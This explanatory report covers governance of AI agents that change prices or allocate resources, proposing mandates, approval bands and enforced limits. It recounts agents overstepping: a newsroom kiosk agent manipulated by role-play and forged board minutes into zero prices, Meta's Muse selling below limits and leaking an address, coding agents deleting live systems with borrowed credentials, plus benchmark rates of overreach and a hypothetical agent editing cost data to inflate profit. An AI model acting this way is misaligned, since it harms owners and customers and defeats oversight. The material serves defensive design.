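# Governing AI agents that change prices or allocate resources without human review

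## What pricing and allocation agents do, and how software gets permission to act

A pricing or allocation agent is software that observes a situation, then chooses and carries out a change to a price or to how a company divides a limited resource. It might divide stock among warehouses, deliveries among drivers or computing capacity among programs. Companies use such agents because the decisions are small, numerous and soon out of date, and because a digital price costs almost nothing to change. In *This time it's personal*, a Bank of England article, Lombardelli and Patel (2026) report that about 15% of UK hotel room rates changed at least once a month in 2005, compared with roughly 80% today. Governing such an agent means deciding in advance what it may change and ensuring that something other than the agent enforces those limits.

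All these agents run the same loop. The agent reads data, such as sales, stock, rivals' prices or the length of a queue, computes a new value, and writes it to a live system, meaning one on which customers, warehouses or other programs act straight away. When it reads again, the data include the effects of its own last change. Most of the risk lies in the write, because a bad value takes effect immediately, for example as a price on the website. If the program only recommended the value, it would do no harm until somebody followed the recommendation.

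The worked examples from here on use an invented retailer. It sells 20,000 items, for which it pays $40 each on average, and keeps them in ten warehouses. Its agent changes the price of every item four times a day, which is 80,000 changes a day, or nearly one a second. The agent also divides each item's stock among the warehouses, so it manages 200,000 separate quantities. If it sets a price of $4 on an item that cost $40, the retailer loses $36 on every unit sold until something corrects the price. If the price changes are evenly spaced, the agent's next chance to correct it comes six hours later.

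### Three kinds of agent

The simplest pricing agents follow fixed rules. A person writes an if-then rule ("if a rival is cheaper, go one cent below"), and once the seller has approved it, the software changes prices without anyone approving each change. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as vastly more common in online retail than complex AI. Amazon offers one to its professional sellers at no extra charge. The seller picks a reference, such as the lowest competing price, chooses whether to price above, below or level with it, and sets a minimum price and, optionally, a maximum. Updates usually take under 15 minutes, according to Amazon's *Automate pricing* page. Walmart's *Repricing during item setup* also describes minimum and maximum price limits.

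These rules are easy to read, but their results are harder to predict because the rules react to other sellers' rules. For an experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues built a simplified repricing dashboard with nine possible prices, one rule for when the seller is winning the sale and another for when it is losing. The dashboard still allowed 67,068 distinct strategies.

Cloud providers have for years sold services that allocate computing capacity automatically, adding machines when work piles up and removing them when it clears. *Agentic Autoscaling through Worker-Pool Orchestration for LLM-driven Text Classification* (2026) proposes a loop that reads the number of waiting tasks and how busy the workers (running copies of the program that does the tasks) are, then starts or shuts down workers at set thresholds. The workers use language models to sort text, but a fixed rule allocates the machines.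 Readers therefore can't reliably tell from the word "agentic" which part of a product can change things, or how.

A learned optimiser uses data to work out which action best serves its objective, the quantity its owners build it to maximise, such as profit. A bandit algorithm tries various prices, gets profit data only for the price it chose, and shifts towards the prices that have earned the most. Reinforcement learning also takes account of the state of the system, such as recent prices or the day of the week, and can weigh an action's later effects as well as its immediate ones. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, explain that both methods must balance charging the best price found so far against experimenting with others, because an algorithm that never experiments learns nothing about the other prices. Some odd-looking prices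 are therefore deliberate, which makes the output harder to monitor.

Short-term rental managers use bandit algorithms mostly for advice. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026), the algorithm usually proposes a price multiplier and a person accepts or overrides it, because prices affect guest relationships and a property's ranking on booking platforms as well as that night's revenue.

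The largest documented use of reinforcement learning is in managing inventory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites 2022 research in which it matched good rules of thumb on some classic inventory problems only after extensive tuning, and often did worse than methods designed for the particular problem. Yet *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 reinforcement learning managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its online store platform, covering over a million combinations of item and warehouse. In one version of the method, a neural network learns a target stock level for each item, and the system orders the target minus whatever is on hand or in transit. With a target of 500 units and 380 already held or in transit, it orders 120. This formula discourages obvious mistakes, such as a large order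 for an overstocked item, but does not rule them out, because the network can in principle learn any target. Xie and colleagues state that their method guides learning without restricting what the system can do, so a company that wants a hard limit on orders has to impose it elsewhere.

The newest kind is the language-model agent, in which a model of the type behind chatbots makes the decision. The model acts by calling tools, which means it writes a request such as "set item 1182 to $52.50" and ordinary software carries it out. The agent can use text that a standard demand model ignores, and when it has several tools, it can combine them in an order nobody specified.

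*AIGP* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow example in live use on Tao Factory, an Alibaba shopping service. The model reads a product's sales history, competitor figures, business targets and customer reviews. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a single number for the change in that day's discount, which must fall within a range allowed by business rules. In a 14-day online comparison, the value of goods sold was 13.21% higher than under the existing system, and return on investment was 7.59% higher. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, report that the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop, and that Delta Air Lines announced that generative AI determines a portion of its domestic fares. They add that such deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

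In computing, some language-model agents have far wider reach. KubeIntellect, a system covered in the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), gives its agents the full control interface of Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run programs across groups of machines, and lets them build new tools on demand. Glia, also in the survey, has agents form hypotheses and test them in a simulator to improve how a cluster schedules work and adds capacity. There is less evidence for letting such agents act than for letting them advise, because researchers working on AI clusters have tested the agents' diagnoses on real production incidents but not their repairs. AIGP also runs on a language model, but its tools limit it to getting one discount wrong at a time, within a range, while an agent with the full Kubernetes interface can get almost anything in the cluster wrong.

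### How one price change gets permission

None of these agents can change a price merely by choosing a new one. The price is stored in a database, which accepts changes only from programs that can prove their identity and have permission to make them. If the retailer's agent decides to cut a kettle's price from $54.00 to $52.50, it must meet both conditions before the database will record the new price.

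1. The agent proves its identity, meaning the record in the company's access system that stands for it. It does this with a credential, a secret such as a password or a cryptographic key. This step is authentication, and it establishes only who is making the request.
2. The access system issues a token, a digital pass that typically names the identity, states what the pass is good for and expires after a set time. A token is itself a credential, and in many systems anyone who gets hold of it can use it.
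3. The agent sends the price database its request, "item 1182, price 52.50", with the token attached.
4. The database, or a gateway in front of it, confirms that the token is genuine and still valid. It then checks the permissions of that identity: what the system will let the holder of the credential do. Here the question is whether it may write to the price field. This step is authorisation.
5. The database stores the new price and records which identity wrote it. The website shows $52.50.

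No step in this sequence checks whether $52.50 is a sensible price. If the agent had sent $5.25 with the same token, the database would have stored that too, unless somebody had added a separate rule about amounts. Amazon's repricing tool has both kinds of control. The account owner sets user permissions to choose which colleagues can use the tool, and the minimum price stops any pricing rule from going below it. A company that sets only the permissions controls who can change its prices but not by how much.

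Software often signs in through a service account, a login made for programs instead of people, and several programs may share one. If the retailer's agent shares a service account with the program that issues refunds, the agent can issue refunds too, even if nobody intended it. The database also records both programs' actions under the same name.

The access system treats all three kinds of agent alike, so a fixed rule and a language model that present the same token get the same access. But they differ in which of their permissions they are likely to use. A rule that only writes prices will never use a spare permission to delete items, while a language-model agent might, because it chooses its own steps. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how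 to keep an agent's permissions to the minimum when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need.

### Who looks at the changes

A company can have a person approve each change before it takes effect. At ten seconds a change, the retailer would need 222 hours of work a day, or 28 people working full eight-hour shifts. Firms with large ranges that want to keep prior approval therefore approve changes in bulk. Zalando, a European fashion retailer, prices about 600,000 products at any time. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes the system it uses for sales campaigns, which forecasts demand at each discount level and then computes the best discount for every product. Zalando built it as decision support, to keep people accountable for the financial result. Staff compare complete sets of discounts for a whole assortment,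 each with a different balance between immediate sales and later profit, and choose one. In 23 controlled trials across 12 markets, the system raised profit by about 6% over the earlier, partly manual method. But a person who approves a whole set mainly judges its totals, and could miss one absurd price among thousands.

Changes can also take effect immediately, with a person reviewing a sample afterwards. If the retailer checks 1% of changes, a reviewer has 800 to look at, which takes a little over two hours. If a fault misprices 50 items all day, producing 200 wrong changes, a random 1% sample will contain two of them on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Sampling usually catches faults that are widespread or long-lasting, but it can easily miss one that misprices a few items for an afternoon. Customers may also have bought at the wrong price before the reviewer sees it.

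With no review, nobody routinely looks at individual changes at any stage, and the company relies on preset limits and alarms. Marketplace repricing tools make it easy to operate this way. Amazon keeps a 30-day history of price changes, but if a seller never opens it, the agent's changes go unreviewed.

It is hard to say how many firms have reached that point. Few publish their plans for pricing with AI (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026, *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*), so researchers turn to surveys and job advertisements. The best survey is the Bank of England's, which covered over 1,600 UK firms in the three months to January 2026. Lombardelli and Patel report that 21% used algorithms to adjust prices in response to demand, capacity or competitors, and that the firms expected this share to reach 31% within a year. The questions covered how firms set prices but not whether anyone approves them.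 In the United States, the San Francisco Fed (2026) found that jobs involving AI made up about 3% of pricing jobs in 2025, up from 0.12% in 2010.

In Revionics' *Retail Pricing Gets Smarter* (2025), a survey of 98 retail professionals, 31% agreed that their leadership trusts AI to make automated decisions within set limits, and 43% planned to explore AI agents for pricing in the next two to three years. These figures are rough at best, because the sample is small and Revionics sells pricing software, so it gains if retailers believe they are behind on AI.

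Surveys of AI in business generally give answers that look incompatible:

- The research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 managers at large companies about five types of AI. For each type, between 54% and 59% said that their team's systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026).
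- In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% of 1,754 organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% let them initiate financial transactions.
- PYMNTS, a business news and research company, found in November 2026 that 89% of large US firms use agents, but that only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently.
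- Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company, put at 10% the share of organisations that let agents decide across several business functions without human approval, as reported in the Russian trade press by Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Vanson Bourne's count includes chatbots and simple process automation, and it relies on what managers believed their own teams ran. EY surveyed only organisations that already use agents. The PYMNTS figure covers agents that still need approval, so the share acting alone must be lower. The Tata figure excludes firms that let agents act alone in only one department. None of the four surveys reports changes to prices or stock separately. Together, they suggest that agents commonly act without review on narrow tasks under fixed rules,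 but that only a minority of firms allow this for decisions involving significant sums of money. No public survey has yet measured how many firms let a language-model agent change live prices without human review.

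## How an agent ends up acting beyond its mandate

A company that lets an agent change prices without review relies on the agent's mandate, objective and permissions being consistent. The mandate states in writing what the owner wants the agent to change, within what limits and why. The objective is what the agent maximises, and the permissions are what its credential lets it do.

An agent's mandate, objective and permissions often differ because different people set them at different times. At the invented retailer, a commercial manager wrote the mandate, which was to set prices and divide stock to earn a steady profit, keep regular customers and deliver nationwide within two days. A data scientist gave the agent the objective of maximising each day's profit. An administrator short of time issued it a credential that can write to every field in the product database.

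### How the three come apart

The objective can reward changes that the mandate rules out. At $54, the kettle sells 100 units a day at a profit of $14 each, or $1,400 in total. At $70, it sells 60 at a profit of $30 each, or $1,800. An agent that maximises the day's profit will charge $70. Some of the customers who now buy elsewhere may never come back, but the day's profit doesn't include those lost future sales. The same agent may empty the two most remote warehouses because parcels cost less to send from the others, and so break the two-day delivery promise. Removing permissions would not help with either problem, because the agent's job is to change prices and move stock.

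Permissions can also be broader than the mandate. The retailer's credential can delete items and rewrite product descriptions, although the mandate covers neither. This gap can go unnoticed for years while the program using the credential only writes prices, until the retailer replaces that program with a language-model agent. Permissions that are too narrow can lead to excessive access too. If the agent's stock transfers keep failing overnight, the engineer on call may let it use an administrator's login.

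Even with a careful mandate, an agent's permissions may let it change the data used to measure its objective. The retailer's agent calculates profit by subtracting an item's recorded cost from its price, and its credential allows it to edit the cost field. Changing the kettle's recorded cost from $40 to $30 would raise the measured profit by $10 a unit without earning the retailer any more money. The manager probably never thought to forbid this. An agent with a general tool for editing the database can make this change, while an optimiser that can only set prices cannot.

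### The confused deputy

An agent can also exceed its mandate by using its authority on behalf of an outsider who lacks it. Security engineers call a program that does this a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a loss of data about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. They could choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When one customer entered the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because of that permission,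 and the billing information was lost.

The compiler's code was correct when written, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the extra permission. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", because it held some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and it had no way to specify which to use for a particular file. He considered the obvious checks and found a fault in each. Refusing every file in another directory would have blocked files that customers had good reasons to use, and refusing the billing file by name would have left the directory's other sensitive files unprotected, along with any added later. Tymshare tried letting a program declare which of two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

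Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would have to supply a capability instead of a file name, and a customer without permission to write to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

The retailer's agent would be in the compiler's position if it read emails from suppliers. Suppose a supplier writes that item 1182 should sell at $41 under a new promotion. The supplier cannot write to the price database, but the agent can. If the agent acts on the email, the database will store the price because the agent's token is valid. A language model makes the problem worse because it receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell which carries authority.

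### A kiosk that staff talked into charging nothing

Journalists exploited this weakness for three weeks in late 2025, as Joanna Stern recounts in The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that also runs simulated vending businesses, put a snack kiosk in the paper's newsroom. A version of Claude called Claudius ran it, with instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. Claudius ordered goods, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Because setting prices was part of its job, it could change them without using anyone else's credentials.

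Claudius followed the rules while only a handful of people were in the chat. Then the paper opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, a reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a giveaway meant to last one day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told the agent that it was breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and used this to demand that it stop charging for goods. All prices dropped to zero. Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The kiosk ended more than $1,000 in the red.

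For the second attempt, Anthropic used a newer model and added an agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise the shopkeeper, Claudius. At first this worked, and Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. But Long came back with forged company documents, including board minutes suspending the supervisor's power to approve decisions and halting all sales for profit. Claudius passed these on to the supervisor, which accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

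Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) helps explain why the supervisor was so little use. The same two agents ran a shop in Anthropic's offices, where discounts fell by about 80% after the supervisor arrived. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

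The Journal's kiosk was an unusually hard test, because the customers were trying to break it and Anthropic had added no special defences. But it still showed a weakness in using one model to check another, since a document that fools the agent running the shop will probably also fool a supervisor built on the same model. In Anthropic's office, the supervisor had told Claudius to keep the margin on every item above 50%, but this was only a message from one model to another. A fixed program that refused any price below cost would have stopped the giveaway in the newsroom, because the minutes could not have affected a check based only on price.

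### A sale the owner knew nothing about

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, overstepped its mandate without anyone tricking it. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. It used his account, so the buyer believed he was writing to Robb. Lautier reports in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur* that Muse accepted 10 Canadian dollars for a keyboard listed at 15 without asking Robb. It also sent the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived that evening, Muse told him that Robb was there, but Robb did not know anyone was coming.

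Meta first responded that, in similar reports it had looked into, Muse had followed direct instructions and asked permission properly. Robb denied that this was true of his case. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press report, partly resolves the dispute. Robb learned that Muse had disclosed his pickup address because he had granted "always allow" permissions when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, which contained the address. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. The permissions therefore covered more than the mandate he had in mind, which he had never written down where software could enforce it.

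Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes one external check, a separate agent called the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed. But checking a message against a standing permission does not help if that permission is too broad. Under Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), users must approve every purchase but can let the agent carry out other tasks without asking each time. Those other tasks include sales, even though a sale also commits the owner to a price. Requiring Robb's approval before Muse accepted any offer would have stopped the keyboard deal.

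Robb's permissions do not fully explain Muse's behavior, because it also crossed two limits he had stated. On another item, Muse appeared to tell a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged as an error. After the keyboard sale, Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test it, but it gave the address to five more people, according to *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, an account of the Guardian's reporting in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

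### Kiro and the 13-hour outage

In the newsroom and on Marketplace, the agents misused access their owners had meant them to have. The best-documented cases of agents doing damage with someone else's permissions involve coding agents, which write software and run commands for engineers.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, let an Amazon coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set of resources the service ran on. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* (2026) based its account on four people familiar with the matter. Amazon has never published its internal report, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* points out,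 so outsiders do not know exactly what the engineers had asked Kiro to fix.

Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A second person normally has to approve such changes, but the engineers did not need that approval in this case. Narrower permissions or a second person's approval could have prevented the outage.

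Amazon says this was "user error, not AI error". It told the newspaper that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In a published reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a system grants to whoever holds the role) and said the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action.

A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the live environment, because the access system would have accepted the deletion from a person or an agent. Amazon is therefore right that the access error was a necessary part of the failure, and that correcting it protects against careless people as well as agents. It is less clear whether an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. Some might have if it looked beyond repair, but without the internal report, nobody outside Amazon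 can judge how reasonable the choice looked at the time.

The comparison with "any developer tool" is weaker. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote it to do so, whereas Kiro chose the deletion on its own. Companies give experienced engineers wide permissions partly because they trust the engineers not to use most of them, but an agent can inherit those permissions without having earned that trust.

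Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if so, an agent whose error rate is no higher than a person's can do far more damage because it makes more changes. Suppose that one price change in a million is disastrous, whether a person or an agent makes it. An employee who changes 100 prices a day would cause a disaster about once in 27 years. The retailer's agent, which makes 80,000 changes a day, would cause one every 12 or 13 days. The same would be true of any automatic system. Conventional trading software, for example, did ruinous damage to the firm Knight Capital in 2012.

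Amazon's later actions suggest that it saw some difference between AI-assisted and other changes. After the Kiro outage, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, for people and agents alike. In March 2026, after a run of outages in its retail business, it moved to require senior engineers' approval specifically for AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had listed such changes as a factor in the outages, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the document. Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was again a user's error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far.

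### A token left in a file

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for another credential, found a token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

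PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane and Railway disagree about whose fault that was. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by task, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which one to pick. Either way, a token that could only manage domains could not have deleted a database.

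A delay would also have limited the damage. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion. PocketOS at first had to use a three-month-old backup, so on a Saturday people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Railway recovered the data by 27 April.

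The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it deleted the volume anyway. When Crane asked why, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of what caused its action, but the sequence of events is clear enough without it. The agent had a task to finish, its own access was not enough, and a more powerful credential was available. A person might have used the token too, but most would probably have first asked why a stray file contained a key to the company's hosting account.

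### How often agents overstep

Press reports are a poor guide to how often agents exceed their mandate, so researchers have built tests to measure it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 44 real cases into 286 tasks and tested four models on them. The tasks left forbidden actions technically possible, so that only the user's instructions ruled them out. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in the task (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in it (17.6%), so a company that defends its agent only against attackers will miss much of the problem. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, although they may simply have been more cautious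 in the runs where they asked.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates of overstepping on 648 tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut. The models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The model that overstepped least, in 3% of runs, finished only 27% of its tasks, so it may have overstepped less only because it was less capable. Most of the overstepping consisted of reading data that the task did not call for, which matters less for a pricing agent than writing a bad value. These rates do not predict behavior in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks that had already produced some overstepping in trial runs. People who checked a sample of 20 tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 14.

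### What carries over to pricing

Most pricing agents now in use are fixed rules or learned optimisers, which cannot search a computer for a stray token, so the PocketOS failure could not happen to them. It could happen to a language-model agent that can open files or run commands, whatever its purpose. The Kiro arrangement is relevant to more agents, because any agent the retailer runs on an engineer's login can make every change to the price database that the engineer can, including changes that result from a software fault.

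The coding cases only partly show how to prevent a pricing agent from exceeding its mandate. PocketOS's agent had no need to delete live data, so a credential without that permission would have stopped it without hindering its work. But the newsroom kiosk agent set its prices to zero using a permission it needed to do its job. A pricing agent therefore needs limits on both the fields it can change and the values it can enter.

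Pricing mistakes can also be harder to notice and to reverse. When Kiro deleted the environment, the service stopped working, but a website with wrong prices keeps taking orders. Railway could restore the PocketOS database from a copy, but restoring the old prices would not bring back goods already shipped. If the retailer's agent set every price to zero and customers bought one unit of each of the 20,000 items, the retailer would have given away stock that cost it $800,000.

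## Writing the mandate, with its limits and approval thresholds

A mandate can prevent losses like these only if software can check it. The retailer's commercial manager asked for "a steady profit", which a colleague would understand but no program can test. A usable mandate lists the fields the agent may change and the limits on each value. It specifies which changes need approval, who gives it and what happens if nobody answers. It should also state the purpose in plain words, because people will have to settle cases that the numbers don't cover.

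### Sorting changes into three bands

The mandate puts every possible change into one of three bands. The agent can make automatic changes without review, needs a named person's agreement for changes in the approval band, and can't make forbidden changes. A change's band depends on its size, how easily the company can reverse it, who it affects and how fast any harm would grow.

Size means the money at stake, which depends on the number of items as well as the percentage. A 5% cut on the kettle is trivial, but the same cut on all 20,000 items within an hour is a major commercial decision, even though each change looks the same.

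It is harder than it seems to judge whether a price change can be reversed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers an obligation such as a contract or a sale. By that test, a price change becomes harder to reverse with each order placed at the new price.

A price rise on infant formula, or a stock transfer that leaves a remote region without two-day delivery, harms people outside the company, so it belongs in a stricter approval band than its size suggests. A mistaken discount mostly costs the retailer. The band should also depend on how quickly the harm builds up. A manager who reads the log the next morning can deal with a mistake that loses $50 an hour, but that is too late for one that loses $50,000 an hour, so a change that could lose that much needs either prior approval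 or a ban.

The strictest of the four answers should decide the band. If the retailer averaged them instead, an irreversible change could fall into a less strict band because the sum involved was small.

Dayos, a Singapore software company with a case study in the IMDA framework, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. It asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. These proportions would not suit a pricing agent, because if 30% of the retailer's changes needed approval, somebody would have to review 24,000 a day.

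*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, recommends a similar division. It would give agents standing permission for routine work that is easy to reverse, and require human approval where the stakes are high. It would also cap the value of transactions for agents that have not yet earned trust. The proposed framework has not been tested.

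### Why people can't approve everything

The retailer could put all 80,000 daily changes in the approval band, but a reviewer needs about 20 seconds to compare each new price with the old price and the cost. At that rate, approvals would take about 444 hours a day, which is the work of 56 people on eight-hour shifts.

Hiring 56 people would not be enough, because people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. Engineers call this approval fatigue, and much of the evidence comes from coding agents. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue.

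The software site Hyrax reports that in a test, Anthropic's human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this comparison to justify making automatic checks the default in its product, so it had an interest in the result.

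Fatigue explains only part of this failure, because even fresh reviewers missed five dangerous commands in six. Some may not have understood what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. (A few cases involved both.)

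People sometimes do better, but not well enough for a company to rely on approval as its only protection against an absurd price. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one at a time let through 40% of the requests that went beyond the agent's task (96 of 238).

Habitual approval also makes the company's records misleading, because the log will show that a person authorised the change even if that person never read it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people in this position merely to absorb the blame. NIST's *Back to the Future* compares habitual approval to an attack in which criminals send login requests until the victim accepts one.

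The retailer should instead base the approval threshold on the number of requests a person can read properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models the problem without testing it on people, argues that a reviewer who gets five requests a day can protect a company better than one who gets 500. If a manager has an hour a day and each request takes two minutes, the limit is 30 requests, or about one change in 2,700. The retailer can then use records of past price changes to find the threshold that only 30 a day would exceed. If changes below that threshold could still do serious damage, the retailer should forbid the dangerous ones rather than send the manager more requests.

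One request can cover many changes with the same cause. If a supplier raises its prices on 600 items, the manager should see a single request showing the total effect, which 600 separate requests would hide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, although a plan also contains more to object to.

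A useful request to approve a price change would give the old and new prices, the cost, the number of items and the most the company could lose. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show how easily someone could undo the action. A reviewer who approves every request within three seconds is probably not reading them. IMDA advises companies to track how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the agent.

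IMDA also suggests refusing an action by default when the approver is unreachable. Refusing a price change keeps the old price, which isn't always safe. If the kettle's cost rises from $40 to $60 while the manager is away, the retailer loses $6 on each one it sells at $54. The mandate could require the agent to withdraw the item from sale in that case.

### The numerical limits

The retailer's limits might look like this, with the kettle (price $54, cost $40) as the example wherever a limit depends on the item:

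| Limit | Automatic | Needs approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (lowest price) | $38 or more (95% of cost) | none | below $38 |
| Ceiling (highest price) | up to $64.80 (120% of the regular price) | none | above $64.80 |
| Largest single change | up to 10% | over 10%, up to 25% | over 25% |
| Largest change in 24 hours | up to 15% | over 15%, up to 30% | over 30% |
| Total exposure (items below cost at the same time) | up to 200 | 201 to 1,000 | over 1,000 |
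| Maximum age of input data | up to 12 hours | none | over 12 hours |
| Stock left in each warehouse | at least 3 days' sales | 1 to 3 days' sales | under 1 day's sales |

When a change falls under several limits, the strictest result applies. The price floor catches a price of $5.25 that should have been $52.50, and the ceiling rules out a $70 price that would raise the day's profit but lose regular customers. Limits set by statute override the company's own.

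The mandate needs a daily limit as well as a limit on single changes, because changes compound. Four cuts of 10% in a day lower a price by 34%. Without a daily limit, an agent could also avoid the approval threshold by splitting a large cut into smaller ones, even unintentionally. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes coding agents that look for another route after a user refuses permission. The daily limit should cover any 24-hour period, because if it reset at midnight, an agent could make two full days' changes within minutes.

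Total exposure is the most the company could lose from all the changes in force at once. A limit on each item doesn't control this total, because 20,000 small losses can add up to a large one. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in the IMDA framework, sets a limit on the total for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum for the combined bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin.

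The maximum age of input data protects against decisions based on outdated information. If the feed of rivals' prices stops on Friday evening, the agent could spend the weekend responding to offers that have ended. Under the retailer's rule, it must stop changing prices once the data are 12 hours old.

If one of these limits fails, the others can partly make up for it. If someone enters the kettle's cost as $4 instead of $40, the floor falls to $3.80 and no longer protects anything. But the automatic limit of 15% a day still keeps the price from falling below $45.90 after one day and about $39 after two, which gives staff time to notice the error.

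A program outside the agent has to enforce these limits. Writing the numbers into a language model's instructions would not be enough, as the PocketOS deletion showed, and IMDA prefers fixed controls to instructions.

### Working out the loss

A simple formula shows how much a wrong price could cost:

**Loss = items affected × units sold per hour × loss per unit × hours to detection**

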